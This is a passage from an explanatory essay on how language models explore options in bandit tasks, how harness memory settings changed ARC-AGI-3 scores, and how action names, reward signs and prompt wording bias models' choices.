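None of these experiments measured how often one of the newest models would abandon the best of five buttons. Harris and Slivkins gave their GPT-5 models the rewards of every button, so the models never had to choose which to try. In Guiomar and colleagues' game, tests earn no reward. RoboQuest also involves vision, movement and a limit on moves. The full bandit runs by Schmied and colleagues and by Gurjar and colleagues used small models from 2024.

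The newest models may well do much better than GPT-4 did. GPT-5-mini already compares average rewards without mistakes, and a reasoning model could work through the UCB formula before every choice. If it can run code, it could use Thompson sampling. But Gemma 2 could compute the right choice and still not make it, so knowing the algorithm doesn't show that a model will follow it.

A convincing test would give a current model the raw record with no hint, repeat a run of several hundred rounds dozens of times, and count the suffix failures. It would also vary the payouts and shuffle the button names between runs, in case the model favours certain names. It would score runs with and without a code tool separately, because a model that hands the problem to a bandit program isn't exploring by itself.

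### Combining a model with a bandit algorithm

In practice, a model doesn't have to do the exploring alone. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, had models predict rewards and left the choice to an algorithm. Their method, LLMP-UCB, asks the model several times what reward each option will bring. It then picks the option with the highest score

S(a) = μ̂_a + β·σ̂_a,

where μ̂_a is the average of the predictions for option a, σ̂_a is their standard deviation, and β is 1. Options on which the model's answers vary receive a bonus, much as rarely tried arms do in UCB. The weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same low prediction every time, the option receives no bonus, however rarely the agent has tried it.

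The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B depend on what determines the reward. In an artificial film recommendation task, the reward depended on features of a text. A version that asked the model about all options in one prompt had a regret of 2.6, compared with 8.2 for the best purely numerical algorithm and 11.5 when the model chose directly. Asking about each option separately was worse than all of these, with a regret of 17.2. When the reward was a simple linear function of numbers, LinUCB, a version of UCB that fits a linear formula to the rewards, had a regret of 36.6, compared with 190.0 when the model chose directly.

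The fact that a problem involves text is not enough reason to use a language model for every decision. Berdica and colleagues also turned the messages in Banking77, the bank customer task, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Ordinary bandit algorithms using these embeddings often matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost. The researchers therefore recommend trying LinUCB on embeddings first, unless the reward clearly depends on a judgement about the text that embeddings are unlikely to capture.

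A language model is more useful when there are too many options to test. Harris and Slivkins used a collection of 1,682 films, with each user's ratings, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the chances of a reward. UCB would normally try every film once before preferring any of them, which would take longer than the 1,000 rounds available. So the researchers had a language model choose 10 or 19 films at the start, and UCB then tested only those. Average rewards over the 1,000 rounds, for 943 users, were:

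| Source of the candidates | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random choice | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

Both models beat both baselines, although neither is a frontier model. Part of the gain may come from choosing films that most people like, since neither baseline favours well-liked films. Telling the models to disregard popularity barely changed the rewards. A longer list is more likely to contain a film that the user loves, but UCB needs more rounds to test it. This may be why Mistral did better with 10 films than with 19.

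Paper titles are an even larger set of options, because a title can be almost any string of words. GPT-4o read a paper's abstract and proposed one, two or five titles for UCB to test. The chance of a reward was the similarity between the embeddings of the proposed title and the real one. The papers were recent, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. In mathematical physics, the average reward rose from 0.64 with one proposed title to 0.74 with five. In experimental nuclear physics, it was highest with two, at 0.79, and fell to 0.75 with five.

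The model uses its general knowledge to discard thousands of hopeless options, which a bandit algorithm could do only by trying them. The algorithm keeps count of the results and retries options that did badly at first by chance, which the older models often failed to do. But it can choose only from the model's list, so if the list leaves out the film a user would like most, UCB will never show it. Harris and Slivkins hope that later systems will use language models to keep narrowing the search towards the most promising options as results come in.

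## What the model remembers between steps

In a five-button bandit, an agent needs to remember only two numbers per button: how often it pressed the button and how often the button gave a reward. Few other problems let an agent summarize its past so briefly. Someone playing an unfamiliar game, for example, can't know on move 4 which details of the screen will matter on move 60.

Because a model's weights stay fixed, everything it has learned about a task must be in the context when it picks an action. The model loses whatever the harness leaves out, unless it can reopen a file that contains a copy. Developers sometimes leave out more than they realise. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Language Models* that some common set-ups delete a reasoning model's private reasoning before the next turn. Examples are the default chat format of Qwen3.6-27B and one of the developer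 interfaces for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What is left of an early discovery

Suppose a player finds out on move 4 that a certain key rotates a bucket, and needs this on move 60 to pour paint in the right place. What a model still has by then depends on how the harness keeps the record:

| Method | What is left of move 4 on move 60 |
|---|---|
| Full record | The screens before and after the move, among everything else |
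| Truncation (cutting off the oldest part) | Nothing, once the record has outgrown the limit |
| Summary | A line about the key, if the summary includes it and gets it right |
| Notes the model chooses to keep | A line about the key, if the model wrote one down |
| Retained private reasoning | Also what the model thought the rotation might be for |
| Written lesson | A rule for the next attempt, such as "rotate the bucket before pouring" |

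A harness can combine several of these. The full record loses nothing, but it eventually becomes too long for the context, and it can hurt performance even when it fits. In Monea and colleagues' classification tasks, Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate with a record of every attempt than with no record at all.

Summaries save space but are unreliable for exact details. Shao and colleagues tested this using GPT-5.4 with a context limited to 32,000 tokens and inputs up to 24 times that size. In one task the model had to preserve important text word for word, and in another it had to keep a Sudoku board up to date while a user sent moves. Summaries sometimes lost information or introduced details that were never there. None of the existing methods was perfect, although the tasks required hardly any reasoning.

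Their alternative is to let the model edit its own context. An ordinary harness adds each output to the end of what is already there, so that

c_{t+1} = c_t ⊕ f_θ(c_t),

where c_t is the context at turn t, f_θ(c_t) is the model's output and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. Shao and colleagues replace this with c_{t+1} = f_θ(c_t), which means that the model determines the whole next context. In practice the context is a file, and the model can delete, shorten or rewrite any part of it with ordinary commands. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long web research, this gave Qwen3.6-27B 11.4% higher accuracy than the best alternative, with 21.5% less computation. In another run, a model that was coordinating several helpers updated its table of their progress 163 times and never needed more than about 8,000 tokens of context.

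### Lessons written in words

Early language agents carried lessons from one attempt to the next as plain sentences. When a model failed a task in *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Cassano and colleagues had it write a short reflection on what had gone wrong. The harness put the latest reflections into the prompt for its next attempt at the task. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the agent eventually solved 130 of 134 tasks. That number includes tasks it solved only after several tries, so it measures recovery from failure more than skill at a new task.

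*ExpeL* (2023), by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, extended the idea to tasks the agent had not tried. The agent collected successes and failures on a set of training tasks. A model then compared them and built a list of general rules, which it could edit or vote up and down as it saw more evidence. For a new task, the prompt contained these rules and similar tasks the agent had solved, and the agent had one try.

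Both methods rely on the model to diagnose its failures correctly, and a wrong lesson can do harm for as long as it stays in the prompt. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by testing the lessons. They had a model use records of earlier runs to propose instructions for managing the context, then kept the instructions that worked best on a separate set of tasks. On tasks not used in either step, accuracy rose by up to 35.9 percentage points.

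### Games that explain nothing

ARC-AGI-3 is a hard test of memory because players have to discover each game's rules and goal for themselves. They have only up to five keys, sometimes an undo button, and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is an easy tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who forgets the first level has to discover its rules again.

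ARC Prize has 110 private games. It uses 55 of them, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models and reserves the other 55, which it guards more closely, for its competition. The private games are harder than the 25 public ones, so public and private scores aren't comparable. The scores below are from the semi-private set unless the text says otherwise.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The slightly newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their replays to find out why. The most common problem was that the models noticed what an action did but couldn't fit it into an account of the whole game. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout.

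Some runs failed because the model remembered something false. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 actions with the wrong theory that a click teleported its character, but the error didn't matter on that level. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines. Opus 4.7 kept its theory, clicked on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. A better memory would not have helped, because the model had already drawn the wrong conclusion from its success.

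GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite fault. In the game ar25, it correctly described how objects moved as mirror images, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as explanations without settling on one. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble compressing its observations into a theory. Later results suggest that the harness may have contributed to the problem.

### Keeping the reasoning between moves

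OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to two features of the official harness. One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

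The harness also cut off the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell and with no other text. One level of the game vc33 takes about 50 moves. On a long level, the model would lose the record of its first experiments before it could finish.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. OpenAI reports only the combined result, so it is unclear how much each change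 contributed.

The same weights can do far better still on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way. One advantage of a program over a summary is that a wrong prediction of the next screen reveals that some rule in the program is wrong. The comparison with 38.3% favors the program method, however, because the researchers could study the public games in advance, and when a game scored below 80, they ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

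A related method keeps the whole history outside the context. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the papers in this year's ARC Prize competition by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. The model then doesn't have to decide in advance which details it will need.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

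In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize itself can't read, and uses compaction for long conversations. These are the scores at each reasoning setting, with total costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

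| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

More reasoning generally raised the score a lot without the adapter, but made almost no difference with it. Every run with the adapter cost less than its Standard counterpart.

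In the bottom row, reasoning was switched off, so there should have been no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably comes from how the adapter handles long conversations. In the Standard harness, the model also did twice as well with reasoning off as at low effort. One possible explanation is that with reasoning off, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it reasons in private and the harness discards that reasoning. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit OpenAI's diagnosis from July.

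In the 98.6% run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

### Astra's shorthand

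Other models had also written themselves notes, but GPT-6 Astra's were unusually compact. It developed a kind of algebraic shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms, and the note lists three changes in the order the model has to make them.

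Another note from the same game, "rotate=(49,18)", records where on the grid the model must click to rotate something. A note from wa30 begins "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what it is carrying (nothing), and the direction it faces.

Such notes hold what the model needs for its next moves in a few dozen characters, while a single grid takes more than 4,000. But they leave out the evidence, so if Astra had misread what a control does, the notes would preserve the mistake without showing where it came from. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that even these notes were a poor substitute for the fuller memory that the adapter provides.

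In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it stored part of its knowledge in programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and then one to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

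### A different harness, a different winner

By November, the best models were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the harness. Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, both with a provider adapter. These match ARC Prize's list, so the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 almost certainly comes from an adapter as well. The scores with the Standard harness look quite different:

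| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads clearly when models have to rely on their notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads narrowly when they can keep their reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness in November, which doesn't change the order. The adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the best models.

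Comparisons over time are just as easy to get wrong. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a very large improvement in under two months. Headlines compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which is unfair because, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

### Which harness measures the model

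ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every model the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, and the model decides what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions.

There is also evidence that scores from elaborate harnesses can mislead. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. According to ARC Prize, a score from such a system partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

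OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation, because every harness involves choices about settings and prompts. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its products, ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes that reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that differ from both its training and those products. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its settings include no information about the games, and any developer can use them.

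ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings open to all users of a company's interface. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

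The Standard harness has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because it would have cost about $40,000. Some of the progress since March may therefore come from the prompt, though a change of wording can hardly explain a rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

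The adapter scores are better evidence of whether a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game from its context. Human testers could remember their thoughts between moves, and the adapter lets a model keep its earlier reasoning without telling it anything about the games. The Standard score measures the narrower skill of writing down everything that will be needed later. That skill matters to developers whose software drops the reasoning. It also leaves a record that people can read, unlike the hidden reasoning that the adapter passes along.

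### Limits of the games

ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. It says the test is tightly bounded in scope and format, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Remembering is much easier in a deterministic environment. If a key rotates a bucket once, it will do so again in the same situation, so the model can usefully record a rule after one observation. In a bandit, one press reveals little, and an agent that noted "blue gives a reward" after one success could be badly wrong. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that a model can keep track of uncertain evidence. Closed goals also help, because the ARC-AGI-3 games signal when a level is complete. In RoboQuest's simulated kitchens, where the robot had to judge for itself whether it was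 done, GPT-6 Astra failed most of the time, although camera images and a robot arm also made those tasks harder.

Training on similar games could also have raised the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, twenty times Opus 4.8's score, but The Decoder reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

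## Action names, settings and the sign of rewards

ARC Prize kept words and familiar symbols out of its games, but most decision problems reach a language model as text, which brings in associations that aren't part of the problem. If two arms of a bandit problem are named "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", a language model will favour the first before it has observed any rewards, because of its training, whereas a bandit algorithm such as UCB would treat them only as arm 1 and arm 2. The story around the task and the numbers used as rewards also create expectations.

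These expectations are often the reason for using a language model, as with the film shortlists of Harris and Slivkins. But they can also cause errors, as in some planning tasks with misleading names.

### The same bandit under different names

In Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, the experimenters kept a bandit's payouts fixed and changed the words. Three arms had mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and a model had ten turns. The arms had one of four kinds of label:

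| Kind of label | Pays 75 | Pays 50 | Pays 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Highest Reward | Intermediate Reward | Lowest Reward |
| World knowledge | Productive Grassland | Rocky Hills | Arid Desert |
| Sentiment | Phenomenal | Typical | Repulsive |
| Random string | f4tjo5 | 88pdak | 4y11s9 |

These were the helpful versions. In the misleading versions, the best and worst arms swapped labels. The experiments used three settings: a plain bandit problem, a farmer choosing between fields, and an online shop recommending clothes. In the shop, the prompt included the customer's preferences and climate, so the world-knowledge labels were items such as a tank top or a flannel shirt. Each turn, the model received the number of times it had chosen each arm and the arm's average reward. The researchers ran every condition ten times and shuffled the order of the arms between runs.

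They divided regret by its largest possible value, 500 points (ten turns with a loss of up to 50 points each). A score of 0 means choosing the best arm every time, and 1 means choosing the worst every time. The baseline, UCB1 (a standard version of UCB), scored 0.15. In the main results each arm always gave exactly its mean reward, so trying all three once and then staying with the best loses 25 + 50 = 75 points, or 15% of 500.

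The first number in each cell is the regret with helpful labels and the second with misleading ones:

| Setting | Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bandit | Rank | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| | Sentiment | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Random string | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Farm | Rank | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
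| | World knowledge | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Sentiment | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Random string | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Clothing | Rank | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| | World knowledge | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| | Sentiment | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Random string | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

With random strings, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB1, so it could evidently handle the task. With misleading rank labels in the plain bandit, it tried an average of only 1.7 of the three arms. OLMo did worst of all in the clothing setting, where it recommended the worst item on every turn of every run. The setting also mattered by itself, since OLMo's regret with random strings was 0.29 when the prompt called the task a bandit problem and 0.47 when it described a farm.

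Gemini mostly tried every arm regardless of its name, but in a five-armed version of the plain bandit with misleading rank labels, it tried fewer than three arms on average and its regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60. Gemini had no limit on reasoning length, whereas Qwen and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens, which may partly explain the gap between the models.

With only ten runs per condition, the smaller differences are unreliable. For Qwen with helpful sentiment labels in the plain bandit, the paper reports 0.09 in one place and 0.27 in another. The rank labels are also an odd test of bias, because "Highest Reward" on the worst arm is a false statement about the reward, and a model that trusts the label is misinformed rather than biased. The clothing names are a better test, because the model is never told whether a customer in a cold climate will want a tank top.

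One of Gemini's runs in that setting shows how an action's name can discourage exploration. The flannel shirt gave a reward of 25, the T-shirt 50 and the tank top 75. After six turns, Gemini had tried the flannel shirt twice and the T-shirt four times. Its reasoning rejected the untried tank top as "a poor candidate for exploration" in a cold climate. A turn later, it chose the flannel shirt again because the shirt's true average might be higher than the 25 it had given both times. This earned 25 points less than the T-shirt would have. Even if the tank top had given only 25, trying it would have earned no less than the flannel shirt and provided much more information.

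### When trusting a name is reasonable

Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a deviation from correct behaviour, since only the rewards matter in a classical bandit. That seems too strict, because the model isn't told that the names are meaningless, and outside experiments a field called Productive Grassland usually does grow more than a desert. A sensible agent would start with the option that has the promising name, but it's harder to say whether it should then check the others.

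Suppose the favoured name belongs either to the best arm or to the worst, and each arm always pays the same. An agent that follows the name for all ten turns loses nothing if the name is right and 500 points if it is wrong. An agent that tries all three arms once and then stays with the best loses 75 points either way. Testing therefore costs 75 points when the name is right and gains 425 when it is wrong. If p is the chance that the name is misleading, testing pays when

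425p > 75(1 − p), or p > 0.15.

So never testing is justified only if the agent is more than 85% sure of the name. That much trust is defensible for a label that literally reads "Highest Reward", but hard to defend for "Phenomenal". Over T turns, testing is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance that the name is wrong is above 1.5/T, so with 100 turns it should test unless it is more than 98.5% sure.

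An agent can instead try the favoured arm, then the middle one, and the third only if the middle arm gives a higher reward than the favoured one. If the names are right, this test loses 25 points instead of 75, and the threshold drops to about 5.6%. This calculation assumes, as in the experiment, that either all the names are correct or those of the favoured and third arms are swapped.

A model can't tell from the first reward that an arm's name is wrong. If the "Highest Reward" arm gives a reward of 25, the model has nothing to compare it with, and 25 might well be the most that any arm gives. The model's mistake is never trying the other arms to check the name.

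Evidence sometimes arrives without a separate test. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, use the example of a key that normally opens a chest but fails 20% of the time by bad luck. There is a 5% chance that the lock has changed and the key will never work. After k failures, the probability that it has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2^k),

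which gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. In their game, trying another tool becomes the better bet above about 44%, so an ideal player uses the key twice before switching. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on nine million games by a player who switched with these probabilities. The networks put 22% on the other tool after one failure and 56% after two. A network can thus learn to balance a familiar expectation against evidence, at least when its training data show how often the expectation fails.

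People seem to check a hint even when it is right. In *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task* (Su, Ho and Gureckis, 2025), people were given a verbal hint and made 20 choices on a five-armed bandit. When the hint named the best arm, people usually chose it first, then spent five to seven turns trying the others. With the paper's example payouts of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70, trying each of the other four arms once loses 150 of a possible 1,400 points. When a hint was false, people learned this from the rewards. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed the same pattern, so it is possible for a language model to check a hint.

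Algorithms that keep exploring can recover from a wrong expectation, but they lose reward in the process. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, proved how large this loss can be in a special case. Here p is the probability that Thompson sampling initially gives to the true description of the rewards. Its worst-case regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and to √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Leaving out constants, the regret is 10√T for an agent that initially gave the true description a 1% chance and 0.1√T for one that gave it 99%.

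*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how accurate a language model's expectations must be to help. The researchers had models guess people's preferences about vaccines, immigration applicants and travel destinations, started a bandit algorithm from those guesses, and then reversed a growing share of them. Where the original guesses roughly matched real preferences, they still helped the algorithm with 30% reversed, stopped helping at around 40% and made it perform worse beyond 50%. On tasks where the models were systematically wrong about people's preferences, the algorithm could do worse than it would without the guesses, even before any were reversed.

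### Losing points instead of winning them

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms paid −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stay the same, and so does the regret of any sequence of choices. (This changes the rewards themselves, unlike describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.)

The models explored far more. With misleading rank labels in the plain bandit, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17, OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28 and Gemini's from 0.27 to 0.18. With misleading clothing names, Gemini's fell from 0.56 to 0.27. With helpful rank labels, Qwen's regret rose from 0.00 to 0.15, the regret from trying every arm once. OLMo's regret also fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in the farm setting with random strings as action names, so the effect doesn't depend on meaningful names.

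To separate the effect of a reward's sign from that of its size, the researchers forced each model to start with the favoured arm, gave it a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it then switched arms. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often after negative rewards than after positive ones. Gemini did so only with the clothing names. The size of the reward had no consistent effect in this test, but it mattered in the full runs. Dividing the original rewards by 100 lowered Qwen's regret with misleading rank labels in the plain bandit from 0.79 to 0.42.

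Austin and colleagues suggest that models interpret rewards relative to a scale learned in training. A simple agent that always picks the arm with the highest estimate, and values untried arms at zero, shows how this could work. If a misleading name leads it to an arm that gives 25, it stays there because 25 is more than zero, and its regret is 1. If that arm gives −75, both untried arms look better, so the agent tries them, finds −50 and −25, and settles on the best, with a regret of 0.15. The language models showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

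A developer could subtract a constant from every reward. This leaves the best action unchanged and may lead a model that explores too little to try more actions, though nobody has shown that it works in longer or more realistic tasks.

### Warning the model

The more obvious remedy is to tell the model about the problem. One version of the prompt warned that action names might be misleading, and another added an instruction to explore. These are the points lost, out of 500, with rank labels in the plain bandit:

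| Model | Prompt | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Basic | 0 | 395 |
| | Warning | 32.5 | 235 |
| | Warning and instruction | 82.5 | 122.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Basic | 20 | 395 |
| | Warning | 72.5 | 315 |
| | Warning and instruction | 82.5 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Basic | 65 | 132.5 |
| | Warning | 75 | 83.3 |
| | Warning and instruction | 82.5 | 115 |

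The warning alone left Qwen and OLMo with heavy losses. Adding the instruction brought OLMo's loss close to 75 points, the loss from a full test, but Gemini, which already tried every arm after the warning, did worse with the instruction added. Results also varied a lot between conditions. In the farm setting, the warning raised Qwen's loss with misleading world-knowledge names from 137.5 points to 225.

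Both additions lower the score when the names are good. On these figures, the warning and instruction together help Qwen only if more than about 23% of the names it is given are misleading. Someone deploying a model will rarely know that share, and can estimate it only by testing the model on tasks with misleading names as well as tasks with fitting ones.

### Two equal planets

Options also appear in an order, even when their names mean nothing. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each planet had gold on 25% of visits. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds under each of four sampling settings and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

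The models almost always chose planet X, which the prompt listed first, for their first visit and rarely switched afterwards. At temperature 0, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its visits to one planet in 97% of its runs, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After a visit without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%. People who had played an equivalent game split their choices almost evenly.

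Wang and colleagues conclude that the models amplify a small bias from the order into a persistent choice. The choices are clearly persistent, but the order explains less of that persistence than their conclusion suggests. Gemini made 61% of its visits to X at temperature 0, and DeepSeek split its visits evenly between the planets at one of the other settings, so many runs must have started on X and got stuck on Y. The order largely determined the first visit, and early luck probably determined many of the later ones.

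The researchers also fitted a standard learning model from psychology, in which the estimated value V of a planet changes after each visit by

A(r − V),

where r is the reward and A the learning rate. For the equal planets the typical learning rate was low, between 0.09 and 0.22. A second number, τ, measures how consistently the player picks the planet with the higher estimate. The researchers capped τ at 5, and every group estimate for the equal planets sat at the cap. That fits rigid choices but doesn't show how rigid they are.

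Sticking with one planet doesn't reduce the gold found when both planets are equally good. In a second condition, X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, and the models did well, with about 73 to 74 finds per 100 visits at their best settings. But X was always both the first planet listed and the better one, so the results don't show whether a model that starts on X would find Y if Y were better. They also don't separate the effect of being listed first from a preference for the letter X.

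### Names in laboratory experiments

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on a similar problem with real data. Five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments in ten batches, with results taken from seven existing datasets on proteins, chemical reactions and materials. One version of the prompt gave the real names. Another generally replaced them with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept chemical properties such as size and charge. A third disguised the whole problem with unrelated words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

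Knowing the chemistry, rather than seeing the disguised version, helped about as much as one extra batch of data on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so the average benefit could be zero. Generic labels with properties often worked about as well as real names. Some names led to worse choices. When GPT-5.4 saw the protein name TrpB, it chose too many aromatic amino acids, which do worse than average in that protein. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 also consistently avoided the best ligand in one of the reactions.

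However, these models revised their expectations too much in response to new data. Akke and colleagues had another model read the models' reasoning and estimate how strongly they favoured each option after every batch. A rational agent can't predict which way its next result will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have moved them. These models' beliefs tended to swing back after moving too far, so their changes were partly predictable. This happened with real names, generic labels and disguised words.

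This result and the three-arm result both fit a model that responds to the evidence it has but gathers too little of it, although they look like opposites. Akke and colleagues found that the models mostly proposed experiments close to ones already in their context. When the researchers removed past results from the prompt and let the models consult them only through a statistical tool, the models chose less familiar experiments, but their scores didn't clearly improve.

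## Equivalent choices described in different words

In the tests with misleading action names, a model could learn from its rewards that a name was wrong, but many decisions come without feedback. If a user asks once whether to accept an offer and acts on the answer, the model has no chance to correct an answer that depended on how the user worded the question.

Researchers test for this by changing a prompt in ways that should leave the decision alone. Here are three such changes to one question:

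| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Question: Should I pay $300 to have my laptop repaired? There is an 80% chance that the repair will work. Answer: |
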